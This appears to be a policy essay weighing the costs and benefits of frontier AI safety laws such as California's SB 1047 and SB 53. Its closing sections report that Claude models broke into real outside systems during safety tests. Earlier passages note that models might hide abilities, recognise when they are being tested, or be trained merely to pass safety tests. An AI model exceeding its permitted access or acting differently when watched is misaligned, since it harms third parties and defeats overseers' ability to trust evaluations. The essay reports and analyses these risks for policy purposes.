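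The value of a test depends on how accurate it is. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of being dangerous. Releasing it brings $50 million in benefits either way, but a dangerous model also does $200 million in expected damage. Without a test, the developer should release it, since the average damage is only $10 million. A perfect test would let the developer withhold the model only when it is dangerous. That would avoid $200 million in damage and give up $50 million in benefits, saving $150 million in those cases, or $7.5 million on average. If the test costs $1 million, the average net saving is $6.5 million.

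A test that catches only one dangerous model in ten is worth $750,000, which is less than it costs. If a test wrongly blocks one harmless model in ten, the lost releases cost $4.75 million on average, and its net gain is only $1.75 million even if it catches every dangerous model. If no model is dangerous, the same test loses $6 million per model, mostly from false alarms.

Representative Lofgren complained in 2024 that the science of testing was underdeveloped. Testers have since become fairly good at measuring some abilities. In cybersecurity, they can give a model a target and see whether it breaks in. Measuring whether a model would try to escape human control is much harder, and Cotra (2026) wrote in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are still "no settled methods" for it. Companies report scores on tests of their models' behavior, but it is hard to tell whether training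 has just taught the models to do well on those tests.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists similar limitations. The company's models might have stronger hidden abilities than it believes, and they might recognize more often that they are being tested. Legally requiring a developer to publish results like these doesn't make them informative.

### The fear of what comes next

Calvin thought many opponents feared the laws that might follow SB 1047 more than the bill itself. He told 80,000 Hours that they saw it as "the first step to shutting down AI development." Aaronson thought this was the only sensible reason for so many tech leaders to fight such a mild bill, but replied that the same reasoning would rule out every AI law. Some supporters did want further laws. Herbert Lin (2024), a researcher who urged Newsom to sign, wrote that the bill would be "the beginning rather than the end"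 and would establish that regulating AI is legitimate.

Ball explained how the growth might happen in *The Political Economy of AI Regulation*. He assumed that AI will threaten the incomes of politically powerful groups, such as doctors and teachers, and that regulators give in to political pressure. He then imagined an official at the Frontier Model Division, the agency that early versions of SB 1047 would have created, in a world where the catastrophes never arrive. The official has little to do except file paperwork. Meanwhile, parents start teaching their children at home with AI, public schools lose pupils, and the teachers' unions demand action. The division oversees the models the parents are using, so its staff re-examine the developer's safety certificates, decide they are inadequate, and perhaps help bring a lawsuit. Legislators reward the division with more staff and wider powers.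 The economist Tyler Cowen also warned that new regulators look for things to regulate.

Ball's argument is stronger if the risks are not real, because officials busy with actual attacks would have less time for schools. On this account, a law against imaginary dangers would do more harm than a law against real ones, the opposite of what Calvin claimed.

Legislators removed the Frontier Model Division from SB 1047 in August 2024, and SB 53 didn't bring it back. New York's RAISE Act is closer to what Ball describes, since it creates an office with the power to write rules. Semafor's *How California’s AI safety proposal could pose more risks* compares the proposal to an older state law that led to years of court battles and held back housing, evidently the California Environmental Quality Act. In 2023 a state appeals court held under that act that the University of California should have studied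 noise from students as an environmental effect, and legislators had to pass a law to undo the ruling. But much of the environmental act's growth came from lawsuits by private groups, and only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53.

Frontier AI laws have multiplied since 2024. California, New York and Illinois now have them, and CSIS also lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. In November 2026 Newsom's administration proposed letting the state order emergency shutdowns. Opponents who predicted that one bill would lead to others can claim to have been right, but vetoing SB 1047 didn't stop more bills from following. After the veto, Calvin said in a statement published by the California State Senate that the bill had "inspired a national movement." The November proposal came after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, so legislators had new evidence as well as a precedent.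 These laws and proposals still concern catastrophic risk, and the drift into schools and other fields that Ball feared hasn't happened, though SB 53 has been in force for less than a year.

Defeating a narrow bill can also lead to broader ones. Ball himself worried about this in *What Comes After SB 1047?*, written the day after the veto. Rob Wiblin, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, had asked whether people worried about extinction should team up with unions, actors and campaigners against disinformation to back one enormous AI bill. Ball feared this would lead to rules for individual uses of AI that made businesses file an assessment whenever they tried something new.

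Calvin thought that if legislators waited for a "really horrific catastrophe," they would write a much harsher law than SB 1047. Such a catastrophe can happen only if the risks are real. But a reader of Ball's newsletter pointed out that an ordinary scandal, such as a chatbot being tricked into producing something racist, might be enough to make politicians write a law in a panic if none existed. A modest law might therefore save developers money even if catastrophes are impossible, but only if it satisfies the public after a scandal.

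### Fifty states and one legislature

Developers who sell a model nationwide may have to follow several states' laws, which costs money whether or not the risks are real. If a first safety framework costs $560,000 and adapting it for each further state costs a tenth as much, complying with fifty states' laws costs about $3.3 million. That is about six times the cost for one state, but only about 3% of the cost of a $100 million training run. Compliance would cost more if one state required something another prohibited, but so far the state laws have mostly converged.

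A single federal law would remove the duplication, but someone who takes the risks seriously may not think that worth losing state laws. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a leaked federal bill that Anthropic drafted as a variation on the FRONTIER Act. Mowshowitz thought the bill wasn't clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law.

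Lofgren's complaint that SB 1047 neglected present harms is partly about lawmakers' time. Lawmakers who work on preventing bioweapons have less time to work on existing problems such as fraud. They use the same amount of time whether or not the bioweapons risk is real, but if it is real, that time may have been well spent. The size of the loss therefore depends on the risk.

SB 1047 probably did not crowd out many other AI bills in California, since Newsom signed 17 others from the same session, by his own count. A better example of crowding out is the bill's own rule requiring data centers to identify their large customers. Ball noted that this rule, a major change on its own, "barely warranted discussion" because everyone was arguing about liability.

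### Newsom's veto and false reassurance

Newsom (2024) vetoed SB 1047 without dismissing the dangers it was meant to address. In his message to the state Senate, he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and disagreed that there was "no problem here to solve." He wanted safety protocols and enforceable consequences for bad actors, and thought a California-only law might well be justified, especially if Congress did nothing.

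He had two main objections to the bill. First, it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialized models might turn out to be just as dangerous or worse. Second, it ignored how people used a model, including whether the system handled sensitive data or made critical decisions, and applied strict standards even to "the most basic functions" of a large one.

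The first objection, that SB 1047 would have falsely reassured people, makes sense only if the risks are real. A critic who calls the catastrophes imaginary can't also complain that the bill would have left people exposed to them. The second objection doesn't depend on the risks being real. Strict rules for a model that sorts email are a burden even if no model could ever make a weapon, and in that case the burden is larger relative to what the rules achieve.

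In the break-even calculation, false reassurance reduces d. Suppose a law lowers the chance of disaster from large models by 0.8 percentage points, but officials relax and the chance from small models rises by 0.3 points. The net reduction is only 0.5 points, less than the 0.6 needed to break even in the $3 million example. Newsom gave no evidence that people would relax, and a published safety report might just as easily make them more worried.

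Calvin told 80,000 Hours it was "just definitely true" that the bill would miss some dangerous models, but said that if someone could build a very dangerous model for $10,000, no California liability law would stop it from spreading. He also thought that a law covering whatever models turned out to be dangerous would leave start-ups unsure whether it applied to them. So covering more models to meet Newsom's first objection would have made the law more expensive for developers of harmless ones.

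Newsom asked for rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems, meaning evidence of how their abilities were developing. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, by Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), came out in June 2025. One of its contributors, Fei-Fei Li, had opposed SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed. Three months after the report, Newsom signed SB 53, which has the same compute threshold as SB 1047. The Carnegie Endowment pointed out that the law would not cover DeepSeek's latest models, although federal testers had found them far easier to hijack than comparable models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Newsom's warning about false security applies to SB 53 too, although it costs developers less than SB 1047 would have.

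Neil had a different worry about reassurance. He expected developers to copy one another's safety plans, because doing what everyone else does is a good defense in court, and a flaw in the common plan would then make them all fail together. This too matters only if the risks are real, and even then copying can help if an attacker needs only one weak model. Suppose each of five plans has a 10% chance of missing a particular attack. The chance that at least one developer's plan fails is 41% if the plans are independent, but 10% if all five developers use the same plan. Copying is worse when safety depends on at least one developer getting it right, for instance when defenders need one trustworthy model to help repair the damage.

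### How speculative the risks are in late 2026

Developers' own tests no longer support the claim that AI models give attackers little help. That was true of the models available in 2024, and critics who called the risks speculative then could point to it. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reported that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts someone would need to develop a new weapon.

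Anthropic restricts its own products in ways that suggest it believes its warnings, though a company may also gain from making its product sound powerful. When it released an earlier model in June, it wrote in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that misuse of the model's cyber abilities could cause "serious damage" without safeguards. The safeguards sent some questions, including some harmless ones, to a weaker model in less than 5% of sessions on average. The current model comes in two versions, and organizations have to apply for the one with fewer restrictions on biology and cybersecurity, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

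Even if a model can help make a weapon, an attacker still has to want to use it, get past the safeguards, obtain materials, do the laboratory work and spread the result without being caught. In 1995 the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, whose members included trained chemists, released sarin on the Tokyo subway. The attack killed 13 people at the time and injured thousands, far fewer than the millions people imagine when they hear of chemical weapons. As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly traced a mass-casualty attack to a frontier model.

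Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten people a year seriously try to use a model for such an attack. One in ten gets past the safeguards, one in twenty of those makes a working weapon, and one in ten of those causes mass casualties. Multiplying these together gives a yearly chance of about 0.5%. A law that halved it would be worth $3 million a year if the attack did at least $1.2 billion in harm, which is about 92 deaths at $13 million each. Anthropic's tests are evidence about whether a model helps with the technical work. They are weak evidence of how many people will try or how many the police will stop, so a skeptic who thinks that almost no one will try, or that the police will stop almost everyone who does, can accept the tests and still reject the law.

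In cybersecurity, the evidence now goes beyond test scores, because Claude models, like OpenAI's, have broken into real computer systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic found three of the cases in its first search, of about 141,000 records, and the fourth in August among records that search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million more records and found nothing else as serious.

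These intrusions happened, so the claim that a model can break into a real system is not speculative. But they caused far less than $500 million in damage, and the models were running without the safeguards that released versions have. All four also happened during safety tests, so only someone who believes the risks are real has to count the danger of testing as a drawback of the law.

The evidence is weakest on whether a model might pursue harmful goals of its own. In its September system card, Anthropic raised its estimate of the catastrophic risk this poses from "very low" to "low," partly because of the recent incidents. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the company's case on behalf of METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but they called Anthropic's report "far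 from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment." They worked only from that internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing.

METR had much more access to company data for its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which considered the danger from models that speed up AI research itself. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

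A skeptic can fairly quote both reviews, since the reviewers agreed that the risk was low. But Jurkovic and colleagues thought so mainly because the models were not yet capable of catastrophic harm, and less because of the company's safeguards and training. If they are right, the estimated risk will rise as models become more capable unless the safeguards improve too.
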